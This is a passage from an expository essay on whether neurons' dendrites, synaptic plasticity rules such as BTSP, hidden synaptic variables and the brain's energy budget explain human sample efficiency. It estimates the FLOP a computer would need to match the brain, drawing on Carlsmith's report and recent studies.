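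The analogy shows that a complicated part can have a simple job, but not that neurons do. Engineers design chips so that only the properties a transistor needs for its job matter, while evolution can exploit any property that helps. In the simulated rat cell, most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, and removing them nearly cut off a whole region of the dendritic tree. This suggests they are more than an accidental quirk, but their purpose could still be simple. Carlsmith reports a suggestion that some active processes in dendrites make up for the fading of distant signals, so that the cell body receives something closer to a plain sum of its inputs. If so, much of the machinery would exist to make the cell behave more like an artificial unit.

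A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions gives a clearer example of useful computation. As an object approaches, the cell seems to multiply two quantities by adding their logarithms, using the electrical properties of its dendrites and cell body. An ordinary artificial unit can't multiply two of its inputs, so the locust neuron computes something that such a unit can't. But a programmer who knows what the neuron computes can do the same computation with a few arithmetic operations.

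Simple models can also predict much of what pyramidal cells do. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study in which a network without a hidden layer explained 82% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's response, and a network with one hidden layer explained 94%. In a 2018 study of another simulated cell, a model that added all its inputs and applied one nonlinear function to the sum predicted the voltage with more than 90% accuracy. None of these models was meant to predict every spike to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that often only the firing rate matters, partly because a real neuron's spikes vary when an animal sees the same thing twice. But exact timing clearly matters in some systems, such as the one owls use to locate sounds.

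Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a single neuron a task that normally needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith would regard success as very strong evidence of the neuron's computational power, though Paul Christiano, one of his advisers, was very sceptical that a cortical neuron could do it. Spieler and colleagues trained their model on harder tasks, including adding two spoken digits, but it had to be larger than the version that imitates the rat cell. They warn against drawing conclusions from this about what real neurons can learn.

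### How much a branching tree can add

A dendrite's tree shape suggests a limit on how much computation it adds. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, made this argument to Carlsmith while advising Open Philanthropy. Many models treat a dendrite as a set of subunits that each add up some of the neuron's inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the total. Because branches only merge on their way to the cell body, a tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 999 places where signals come together, so the number of nonlinear steps can't exceed the number of inputs.

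Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, charging 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a nonlinear step. A point neuron adds everything and applies one nonlinear function:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic subunits with 100 inputs each. The cell body adds the ten results and applies a final nonlinear function:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

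The subunits let the neuron compute functions that a point neuron can't, for only 11% more work. At the extreme, every input has its own nonlinear step, and there is nothing left to add within a subunit:

1,000 × 10 + 1,000 + 10 = 11,010 FLOP

This is about eleven times as much computation as the point neuron needs. Ten FLOP is also a high estimate for a nonlinear step, since the most common nonlinear function in artificial units takes about one. Using one FLOP instead would lower the limit to a factor of two.

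The seven-layer network far exceeded this limit because it isn't a tree. Each channel in its first layer receives every input, which separate branches can't do. The leaky memory neuron with branches is closer to a real dendrite, and its eightfold increase in computation is below the limit. Real dendrites aren't perfect one-way trees either, since spikes can travel outwards from the cell body and affect many branches. Several experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument plausible, but one was sceptical.

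The limit also depends on charging for every synapse at every time step. Brain estimates often charge only when a spike arrives, because a silent synapse has nothing to add. Suppose each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, so that on average one spike arrives each millisecond. The point neuron then needs 1 addition and 1 nonlinear step, or 11 FLOP per millisecond. If the neuron has 100 subunits and a program recalculates all of them every millisecond, the total is:

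1 + 100 × (10 + 1) + 10 = 1,111 FLOP

That is about 100 times the computation the point neuron needs, and with 1,000 subunits it would be about 1,000 times. The subunits need no more computation than before, but the point neuron now needs much less. The elevenfold limit therefore holds only for estimates that count every synapse at every step. In an estimate based on spikes, dendrites could account for most of the computation.

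A program that skipped subunits with no recent input would save only about half of this computation. In the simulations by Beniaguev and colleagues, the NMDA current took about 70 milliseconds to fade to a third of its peak. A subunit with ten synapses, each receiving one spike a second, would have had an input within the last 70 milliseconds about half of the time. With 100 subunits, the neuron would still need on the order of a million FLOP/s, far below 2 × 10¹⁰.

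### Human and rat neurons

If extra computation in neurons helps to explain human learning, it would matter whether human neurons do more of it than those of other animals. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2024), in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. For each cell, they trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate it. They then converted the network's AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

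index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9, so a higher value means the cell was harder to imitate. The average was 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore rarely ranked a silent millisecond above one with a spike, but it did so about twice as often for human cells as for rat cells.

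Size explains much of the difference, as the total area of a cell's dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) reports a total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres for rodent cells. A larger dendritic tree has room for more synapses and more separate regions. Eyal and colleagues estimated that a human cell in these layers could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with about 14 in a similar rat cell. The human cell may therefore compute more in total without computing more per synapse.

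Aizenbud and colleagues also report that 23 measurements of a cell's shape together explain the index completely. This means very little, because a linear fit with 23 measurements and a constant can match almost any 24 numbers.

Synapses also explained part of the difference. Based on earlier experiments, Aizenbud and colleagues gave the human cells stronger NMDA currents that respond more sharply to voltage. When they gave every cell rat synapses instead, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. The result therefore depends partly on how well those experiments describe human synapses in general, and Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge a 2022 study that disagrees.

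The final version appeared in PNAS in July 2026. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports that the models leave out some of the active ion channels in dendrites because nobody has measured them well enough in human cells. On Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, where the team released its trained networks, the names of all 24 cell models include the words "passive dends". The index is therefore weak evidence about the calcium spikes behind the XOR result. In the scores posted there, three layers were enough to imitate every cell, human or rat, with an AUC above 0.991, roughly the standard that had required five to eight layers in 2021. The two tests were not identical, but the result suggests that NMDA receptors alone did not account for the earlier number of layers.

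*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira et al., 2025) compared one human cell with one rat cell and also found the human cell harder to imitate, at each of several network depths. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* (2026) found many narrow points along human dendrites, which might divide the dendrites into still more compartments. It is still a hypothesis that each compartment produces its own local spikes.

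The Hebrew University's press release on AlphaGalileo, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, goes beyond these results. It describes human neurons as more complex than those of "other mammals" and suggests that a single human neuron could help tell cats from dogs. The study compared humans only with rats, and its cells were given random input and no task. A comparison with monkeys or chimpanzees would be more informative about human learning because their brains are much more like ours. Dolan lists nonhuman primates among the team's next subjects.

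## Whether the neuron's extra machinery takes part in learning

The networks that imitate neurons copy cells whose synapses never change, so we can't use them to measure how quickly a neuron learns. A cell that is very hard to imitate might still need thousands of repetitions to learn anything new. The extra machinery can explain human sample efficiency only if it reduces the number of experiences a learner needs, in a way that artificial networks don't already match.

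### One-shot learning in the hippocampus

The clearest case of fast learning in single neurons comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to remember events. Many pyramidal cells in its CA1 area are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at a particular spot, called the cell's place field.

Most theories of plasticity derive from a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, in which a synapse strengthens when the sending cell repeatedly helps to fire the receiving cell. In the laboratory, strengthening a synapse this way usually takes dozens of pairings, with the two cells active within tens of milliseconds of each other. But an animal often has to learn from a single event that lasts several seconds.

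In 2017 Jeffrey Magee's laboratory reported a much faster rule. As mice ran laps on a treadmill, the researchers recorded from inside CA1 cells that had shown no place field for at least five minutes. Occasionally a cell's dendrites produced a plateau potential, a calcium-driven pulse that lasts a few tenths of a second and makes the cell fire a burst of spikes. On later laps, the cell fired near the place where this had happened. The field appeared after natural plateaus on an average of only 1.4 laps. The researchers also triggered plateaus by injecting current, which they did on about five laps.

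The new place field began at spots the mouse had passed nearly four seconds before the plateau, when the cell had been silent. The field was also wider if the mouse had been running faster, as expected if the cell strengthens every input active within a few seconds of the plateau. With a window of milliseconds, speed would have made almost no difference. In slices of hippocampus, five pairings of an input with a simultaneous plateau tripled the strength of the synapses. The synapses still strengthened when the input came about three seconds before the plateau or two seconds after it.

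The researchers named this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). In their model, each active synapse keeps a local trace that fades over about a second, and the plateau produces a signal throughout the dendrites that fades in about half a second. A synapse strengthens according to how much its trace overlaps with this signal. An ordinary output spike is too short to produce much of the signal, so here the dendrite's machinery does help the cell to learn.

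Place fields can also form without BTSP. Sumegi, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, imaged mice running through a virtual corridor. They took two features as signs of BTSP, a first burst larger than the later ones and a field that then shifts backwards along the track. Excluding ambiguous cases, they found 311 new fields with both signs and 58 with neither. They also saw many large calcium signals that created no field, so a strong burst alone isn't enough. Ordinary timing-based plasticity may be another route, since Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, report that irregular firing can stretch it to the timescale of behaviour.

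The rule seems to apply to more than places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that when light was used to set off plateau-like events in single CA1 cells of mice learning an odour task, the cells developed new responses to odours. According to *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, it is still unknown whether BTSP operates in the neocortex. That is a large gap for a theory of human learning. Some learning is gradual even close to the hippocampus. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* found that grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, took days to settle on a stable map of a new environment.

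### Fast storage and fast learning

A few lines of code can simulate BTSP. Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity*, treat each synapse as either on or off. A plateau opens a ten-second window, and each synapse that receives input during it switches with probability one half. Switching in both directions simplifies an earlier finding, from *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, that BTSP strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones. Plateaus occur at random in each cell, about once every 2,000 seconds, so the probability that a cell's window is open during any given event is about 0.005. The model has 39,000 CA1 cells, a tenth of the number in a rat, so each event recruits about 195 of them.

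The network receives each pattern only once. If a cell had a plateau while the network was learning a pattern, that pattern later gives the cell a much larger total input than other patterns do, so a firing threshold between the two levels separates them cleanly. With tens of thousands of patterns stored, the network could still recall a pattern when a third of that pattern's active inputs were missing. It did about as well as a Hopfield network, the classic model of this kind of memory, which needs finely graded weights.

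The cells in this model are simple threshold units without branches. The plateau matters only as a switch that turns learning on, and a programmer can add such a switch to an artificial unit without simulating a dendrite. *The calcitron* similarly simplifies BTSP to supervised learning from one example, in which a teaching signal strengthens the synapses active at that moment and weakens the others.

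Storing an event after one exposure is also easy for a computer. A language model can use a fact that appears once in its context, and a program can save a record in a single step. Turning a few events into a lasting skill is harder, and BTSP doesn't do that by itself. In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 2,511 cells for a week while ten mice learned to use a light shown to the left or right eye to tell which of two places would have a reward. Single cells could acquire a place field in one lap, but the mice improved gradually over seven days of about 126 laps each.

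Fast storage could still reduce how much experience an animal needs, because an animal that stores an event at once can replay it many times and learn slowly from the replays. AI systems that play games already do this with recorded play, so this benefit wouldn't distinguish brains from them either.

A better test is to remove part of the machinery and count how many trials an animal then needs. BTSP appears to depend on αCaMKII, an enzyme that stays active after the calcium that switched it on has gone. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2023), Xiao, Li and colleagues found a profound deficit in BTSP in mice with a mutation that makes the enzyme's signalling faster. In 2005, Irvine, Vernon and Giese had tested whether mice with the same mutation could learn to avoid a danger. The mice learned poorly from a single trial but formed lasting memories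 after repeated training.

This is the best evidence that some of the neuron's machinery reduces the number of experiences an animal needs. But the mutation also disrupts ordinary Hebbian plasticity, so the extra trials can't be attributed to BTSP alone. The enzyme's effect depends on its acting slowly, and the simulated cells that took a seven-layer network to imitate did not include it. The finding is therefore better evidence that neurons have chemistry useful for learning than that they perform a lot of computation on each spike.

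### Separate branches for teaching signals

Dendrites might also let the brain learn from less experience by solving the credit assignment problem. If n neurons each make a small random change and the brain then receives a single reward signal for the result, each neuron's effect on the reward is mixed with the effects of all the others. If the effects are about equal in size, the combined noise is about √n times larger than one neuron's effect, and averaging it away takes about n trials, or about 10,000 trials for 10,000 neurons. A learning rule that gives each neuron its own error signal avoids most of these trials. The neuroscientist Blake Richards told Carlsmith that people seem to learn from less data than the random method would need.

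Backpropagation provides individual error signals, but in a point neuron such a signal would change the output as well as the learning. Several theories published since 2017 solve this by using different parts of the dendritic tree. Inputs from earlier stages arrive near the cell body and drive the cell's ordinary spikes. Feedback from later stages arrives at the apical tuft, which is far enough away to have little immediate effect on the output. The tuft's activity then determines whether the synapses near the cell body strengthen or weaken. In the simplest version, each of those synapses changes by

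Δwᵢ = η × e × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of input i, e is the error signal in the tuft and η sets the size of the step. Marblestone favoured theories of this type in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*. He didn't think that point neurons could fully explain why the brain's circuits look as they do. He also thought that letting the error signal update the other synapses would take little computation.

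CA1 cells have roughly this arrangement. Their tufts receive input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, while the place information that BTSP stores arrives lower down. Grienberger and Magee (2022), in *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, trained mice to find a reward at a fixed point on a treadmill belt. The density of place cells near the reward more than doubled during the first session. This increase didn't happen when the researchers used light to silence the entorhinal inputs while the mice were within 18 centimetres of the reward. In another environment, a flashing light came on 50 centimetres before the reward, and both the entorhinal activity and the place fields became more concentrated around the light than around the reward.

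The entorhinal input therefore seems to direct learning towards what matters. It looks less like an error signal specific to each cell, because only 19% of the axons fired at consistent places from lap to lap. The mice licked and ran normally when the researchers silenced their entorhinal inputs, presumably because this affected only a small part of the hippocampus. The experiment shows that the input shapes what CA1 cells represent, but not that a mouse needs more laps to learn without it.

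Recordings from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, first released in 2023, come closer to the theory. Francioni and colleagues let mice turn a striped pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two groups of four or five cortical neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in the other turned it away. Because the researchers had chosen the groups, they knew which neurons should become more active and which less. They compared activity in each cell's tuft with activity in its body. The difference carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs in the two groups, and it predicted how the cells' activity would change as the mice learned. A single reward signal sent to every neuron couldn't produce this result.

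If this result holds in general, dendrites probably help animals learn from fewer trials than a simpler brain would need. But it wouldn't explain why people learn more efficiently than machines, because backpropagation already gives every unit in an artificial network an exact error signal without dendrites. To explain the human advantage, the brain's error signals would have to be better than those of backpropagation, and recordings of this kind don't test that.

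Programmers can also build networks that learn from local errors. Nilsson and Kleyko (2026), in *A Programmer's Guide to Cascaded Adaptive Combiners*, describe a neuron model based on the behaviour of ion channels. One set of inputs provides a target, and the neuron learns to match it using the other set. Each layer is trained to correct the error left by the previous layer, so no error signal has to travel back through the whole network. On handwritten digits, the error rate approached 1.5%. But for the main experiments they replaced the biological model with a plain linear version and solved for its weights using the whole training set at once. They didn't test whether the network could learn from fewer examples.

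### Synapses with several hidden variables

If a synapse changes a lot after one experience, it stores a memory quickly, but later experiences soon overwrite it. Smaller changes make memories last longer, but forming a strong one takes more repetitions. Neuroscientists call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. It applies to learning that is both quick and lasting, which is where people and machines differ most.

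Stefano Fusi and others have proposed that a synapse avoids the dilemma by storing more than its current strength. In the 2005 cascade model, a synapse is either strong or weak, but each state has several levels of stability, and the more stable levels are harder to reverse. Benna and Fusi's 2016 model gives each synapse a chain of variables, which they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and an experience quickly raises or lowers it. Liquid then flows slowly between the first beaker and the larger ones behind it. The levels in those larger beakers reflect older experience, and the flow gradually brings the first level back towards them.

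*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* compares how quickly different kinds of synapse forget. Suppose that N synapses store a series of unrelated memories, each presented once. Let m be the strength of one memory relative to the noise from all the others, after t more memories have arrived. Leaving out constant factors, the formulas are:

simple on-off switch: m ≈ √N × p × e^(−pt)

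cascade model: m ≈ √N / (t log T)

Benna and Fusi's model: m ≈ √(N / (t log T))

Here p is the probability that a simple synapse switches when a new memory calls for it, and T is the longest time over which the more complex synapses can hold a memory. A memory becomes unreadable when m falls to about 1. With a million synapses, the formulas give roughly these results, taking the best case for the two complex models:

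| Type of synapse | Strength just after learning | Later memories before it becomes unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, always switches | 1,000 | 7 |
| Simple, switches 1 time in 100 | 10 | 230 |
| Cascade | 200 | 200 |
| Benna and Fusi | 300 | 90,000 |

The slow simple synapses would need about 35 presentations of the same memory to reach a strength of 300, whereas Benna and Fusi's synapses reach it in one. So hidden variables can reduce the number of repetitions a learner needs, and the memory also lasts far longer. But the calculation concerns unrelated patterns that the network only has to recognise later. It doesn't show that such synapses would help a learner find a general rule from fewer examples.

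Nobody has established that real synapses contain a chain like this, though they have plenty of molecular parts that could form one. Vaidya and colleagues found something similar at the level of whole cells. Of the place cells active on the first day, about 35% kept the same field on the second day and 6% kept it through the seventh. But cells that had been active on more days were more likely to be active again, usually at the same place. A model with several levels of stability fitted this pattern. At the start of each session, the cells' old fields were weak or absent until a new plateau restored them, so the cells hadn't simply kept their strengthened synapses. A cell's long-term memory seems to be partly a greater tendency to relearn the same thing.

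Simpler mechanisms can also protect old memories. Wu and Maass's model, which has no hidden variables, recalled the first 100 patterns in a list of 10,000 about as well as the last 100. Few cells take part in each memory, and random plateaus spread the memories evenly, so new memories seldom overwrite old ones.

Software can copy the hidden variables fairly easily. In 2018, Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 of them to each synapse of an artificial network and found that it forgot less when it switched between tasks. According to Carlsmith, the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, though the extra variables take up memory. Standard AI training already stores extra numbers for each parameter. The popular method Adam, for example, keeps two running averages, but it uses them to adjust the size of each step rather than to protect old knowledge.

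### Memory inside the cell

Charles Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that much of memory isn't stored in synapses. Animals remember quantities such as distances and durations, and they calculate with them. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can run almost straight home, although it has made that journey only once. Gallistel thinks this requires a memory that can hold a number and later supply it to a calculation, as a computer's memory does. A synapse's strength changes for many reasons and doesn't obviously represent any one quantity, so he suggests that neurons store numbers in molecules inside the cell.

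His favourite evidence comes from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex. If a puff of air follows a tone after a fixed delay, an animal learns to blink just before the puff, and its Purkinje cells learn to pause their firing at the right moment. In the usual theory, other neurons supply signals that peak at different times after the tone, and the Purkinje cell's synapses select the ones with the right delay.

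Johansson and colleagues tested this in ferrets in 2014. They bypassed the earlier neurons by stimulating the Purkinje cell's input fibres directly, with a signal that contained no information about time. They paired this with stimulation of the fibre that normally responds to the puff, and used a drug to block nearby inhibitory neurons. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause with the right timing. This is strong evidence that the timing mechanism is inside the cell, and it explains why Marblestone made an exception for cells in the cerebellum.

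Critics of Gallistel's interpretation reply that the cell might contain many chemical processes with different built-in delays, and that training might select the ones with the right delay. The cell would then not need to store a number. In 2015 Johansson and colleagues found that a glutamate receptor triggers the learned pause, so the memory could still depend on machinery at or near the synapses.

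This kind of learning is also slow, which matters more for sample efficiency. Blink conditioning usually takes a hundred pairings or more. The Purkinje cell may store something that a point neuron can't, but it needs many examples to learn it. Gallistel's ant is a better example of fast learning, though nobody has shown that it stores its route in molecules.

Other evidence favours synapses as the main store, at least in the hippocampus. When Magee's laboratory paired one set of inputs with plateaus in slices, a second set of inputs to the same cell didn't strengthen significantly. The larger synapses reported in *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* are what one would expect if experience had strengthened them. Neither result rules out a further store inside the cell. Eric Jonas, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, found none of the arguments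 he had heard for a limit on how much information a neuron can hold convincing.

If neurons do store numbers in molecules, computers could easily reproduce the function, because they already store numbers and use them later. The hard part would be discovering what the neurons store and how they use it.

### The cost of the learning rules

Carlsmith collected rough estimates of how much computation different learning rules need. He relied mainly on conversations with experts, and marks the figure for multi-variable synapses as very uncertain:

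| Learning rule | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOP per synaptic update |
| Gradient methods such as backpropagation | about 2 times a network that doesn't learn |
| Synapses with several variables | perhaps 2 to 30 times a network with one parameter per synapse |
| Random changes, kept if they bring reward | less than 2 times a network that doesn't learn |

By the usual rule for AI, training a network with backpropagation takes three times as much computation as running it, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter guessed a factor of two, and cited work on calculating gradients automatically that gives a factor of six at worst. Richards suggested allowing ten times as much computation for learning as for a simple spike. Carlsmith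 settled on 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. With about 10¹⁴ such spikes a second in the whole brain, learning would need 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or ten H100s at the top of the range.

Some experts thought that reproducing the brain's learning could take much more computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording proposed that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses when it learns. A neuron has far more channels than synapses, so a program that had to adjust each channel separately would have many more adjustments to compute.

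Carlsmith's main reason for expecting learning to require less computation is that much of its chemistry is slow. Signals that depend on diffusing molecules can take seconds, and biologists call a gene's response rapid if it happens within minutes. Physical rewiring is slower still. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, disappear over two weeks while new ones form. At 5%, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would replace about 4 million a second. A program could use 24 million FLOP on each replacement before the total reached one FLOP per spike.

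The argument is weaker for changes that are rare but need constant preparation. In BTSP, a synapse strengthens only when a plateau occurs, but every input has to leave a trace in case one does. Carlsmith notes that updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for each operation in the update. But a program can avoid most of this work by recording when the last spike arrived and calculating how far the trace has faded only when that value is needed. If the calculation takes 5 FLOP for each of a CA1 cell's roughly 30,000 synapses, one plateau every 2,000 seconds adds an average of 75 FLOP/s. Recording the traces takes more computation, but only a few FLOP per spike.

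Marblestone thought a synapse might have dozens of internal states, and that setting them could take a lot of fast computation even if their effects appeared slowly. He still considered thousands of FLOP per spike "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy. But he warned that current instruments can't follow individual molecules at work, and that better ones might reveal faster changes and more complicated logic.

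## What the brain's energy budget shows

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a datacentre, and people often take this as a clue to how well it learns. That inference combines three claims: that energy limits how much the brain computes, that learning itself uses energy, and that scarce energy makes a brain learn better. Only the third would help explain human sample efficiency, and it has the least evidence.

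### Where the energy goes

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how the human cortex uses its energy. He used measurements of the cortex's glucose consumption and scaled up earlier estimates for rat neurons to human size.

| Use of energy in the cortex | Share |
|---|---|
| Keeping neurons at their resting voltage | 28% |
| Keeping glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) at theirs | 10% |
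| Reversing the ion flows that spikes cause | 13% |
| Calcium movements and recycling of transmitter | less than 2% |
| Everything unrelated to signalling | about half |

A neuron at rest constantly pumps sodium out and potassium in, because both leak back. Each spike lets more ions cross the membrane, both in the cell that fires and at its synapses on other cells, and the pumps have to move those ions back too. A single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. About half goes to the currents at the receiving synapses, and a third goes to carrying the spike along the output fibre.

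The budget leaves about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ ATP molecules a second for pumping ions after spikes. One spike needs 2.2 × 10⁹ of them, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so the average neuron can afford

6.5×10¹⁸ / (2.2×10⁹ × 1.9×10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or one spike every six seconds. When Lennie chose every assumption to make spikes look cheap, the answer rose only to 0.94. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, uses an average of 0.7, from a 2014 paper on firing rates. All of these are far below the ten spikes a second that Lloyd and Reilly assumed when they counted the brain's molecular operations. By Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally gets, and 13 would take more than the whole body's supply.

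Active neurons fire much faster than average, so most others must fire little or not at all. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for one neuron in 312 to be sending one at any time.

This is good evidence that energy limits how often neurons fire. It is weaker evidence of a limit on how much they compute, because a neuron can do a lot with its inputs before it fires. Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike doesn't separately count the local spikes that dendrites produce. About 6% of the energy for an ordinary spike goes to sending it back through all the dendrites. If a local spike uses as much energy as that, and dendrites spike five to ten times as often as cell bodies, as the recordings from living rats suggest, local spikes would add 30 to 60% to the energy used per output spike. The cortex could offset this by firing roughly a third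 less often. Local spikes could use more energy than this, since some last much longer than ordinary ones, but the amount doesn't look prohibitive.

The energy budget is also evidence against the idea that people learn well because their neurons get more energy. A spike in the human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat's, yet human cortex burns glucose at a third of the rat's rate. Lennie concludes that far fewer neurons are active at once in people. If spikes take that much energy, neurons that compute more per spike may be an advantage, which would fit Aizenbud and colleagues' finding that human cells are harder to imitate than rat ones. But two species are too few to establish a pattern.

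### Computing and communicating

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the budget differently, into the energy neurons use for computation and the energy they use to send the results to other neurons. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, which includes spikes and the release of transmitter.

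On these figures, doubling the computation that neurons do would raise the total only from 3.6 to 3.7 watts. Energy use would then be no reason to expect neurons to be simple. Complicated neurons might even save energy, if a cell that computes more by itself needs to send fewer signals.

The ratio depends heavily on where one draws the line between computation and communication, though. Lennie estimated that about half of the energy a spike requires is used at the receiving synapses. A neuron begins to combine its inputs there, so this energy could reasonably be counted as computation. Computation and communication would then take similar shares of the energy that goes into spikes.

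Computers also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* notes that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The paper proposes giving artificial networks active dendrites to reduce the energy spent moving data. The proposal supports the view that a dendrite's computation is useful, but it also suggests a use other than learning. Brains may have elaborate dendrites mainly because these reduce the amount of wiring and the number of spikes needed.

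### The physical ceiling

Physics sets an upper limit on one kind of operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Resetting a bit to zero turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible arrangements shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 for each bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is

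1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0×10⁻²¹ joules per bit

and 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would therefore allow

20 / (3.0×10⁻²¹) ≈ 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second

The brain would reach this ceiling only if it spent all its energy erasing bits and wasted none. Carlsmith cites estimates that housekeeping uses a quarter to two fifths of the energy, but waste lowers the rate far more. An ATP molecule supplies about 20kT, so the energy in a single spike could in principle erase about 70 billion bits, whereas a spike conveys a few bits at most. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron computes about 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the ideal. At their figure of 0.1 watts, this gives roughly 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second for the whole cortex, or fewer than 20 per neuron. That is 20 billion times below the ceiling, though they define computation narrowly, so the brain may well process more.

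Converting the ceiling on bit erasures into FLOP/s also requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. If each erases about eight, 20 watts allows about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The multiplier circuits in today's chips erase many more, which lowers the figure to about 10¹⁹. But a computation can in principle avoid erasing anything if its input can be recovered from its output. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors doesn't have to erase any information, because multiplying the factors gives the number back, yet finding them can take an enormous number of steps. The ceiling on erasures therefore isn't strictly a ceiling on the FLOP/s that a computer would need to match the brain.

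Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought that performing the brain's tasks takes fewer FLOP than the number of bits the brain erases, probably by several orders of magnitude. One of them, Michael Frank, thought that some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible, which would weaken the argument.

Even so, the ceiling is a useful check on the largest estimates. Imitating every neuron with Beniaguev's seven-layer network would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A brain that did this arithmetic with eight-bit erasures would need more than 20 watts even if it wasted no energy. Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would require it to waste almost no energy. Neurons must therefore get their results in some other way. Imitating them with the leaky memory neuron with branches would take only about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

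### What a memory costs

Carlsmith also used Lennie's budget to estimate how much computation goes into learning. If ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, less than half remains for learning and everything else. Simulating both signalling and learning should therefore take less than twice as much computation as simulating signalling alone.

He reached "more than half" by adding 28% for resting potentials, 13% for reversing ion flows and 13% for spikes. But the last two are the same item in Lennie's budget, so signalling uses 41%, leaving 59% for everything else. The upper limit should therefore be a factor of about 2.4. This correction matters little in practice, because much of the remaining energy is used for tasks such as moving materials along a cell's branches.

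A more serious weakness is the assumption that energy use is proportional to the amount of computation. Carlsmith finds the idea suggestive, since it would be surprising if the part of a computer that did 99% of the processing used less than half of the power. But he calls the inference naive and points out that a process can use very little energy and still take a lot of FLOP to model. By Levy and Calvert's definitions, the cortex has this surprising property, since computation uses about 3% of the energy in their budget. A learning process that needed many FLOP to simulate could easily fit within that share. The error can also go the other way, because building new proteins at a synapse may take a lot of a cell's energy but correspond to changing one number in a program.

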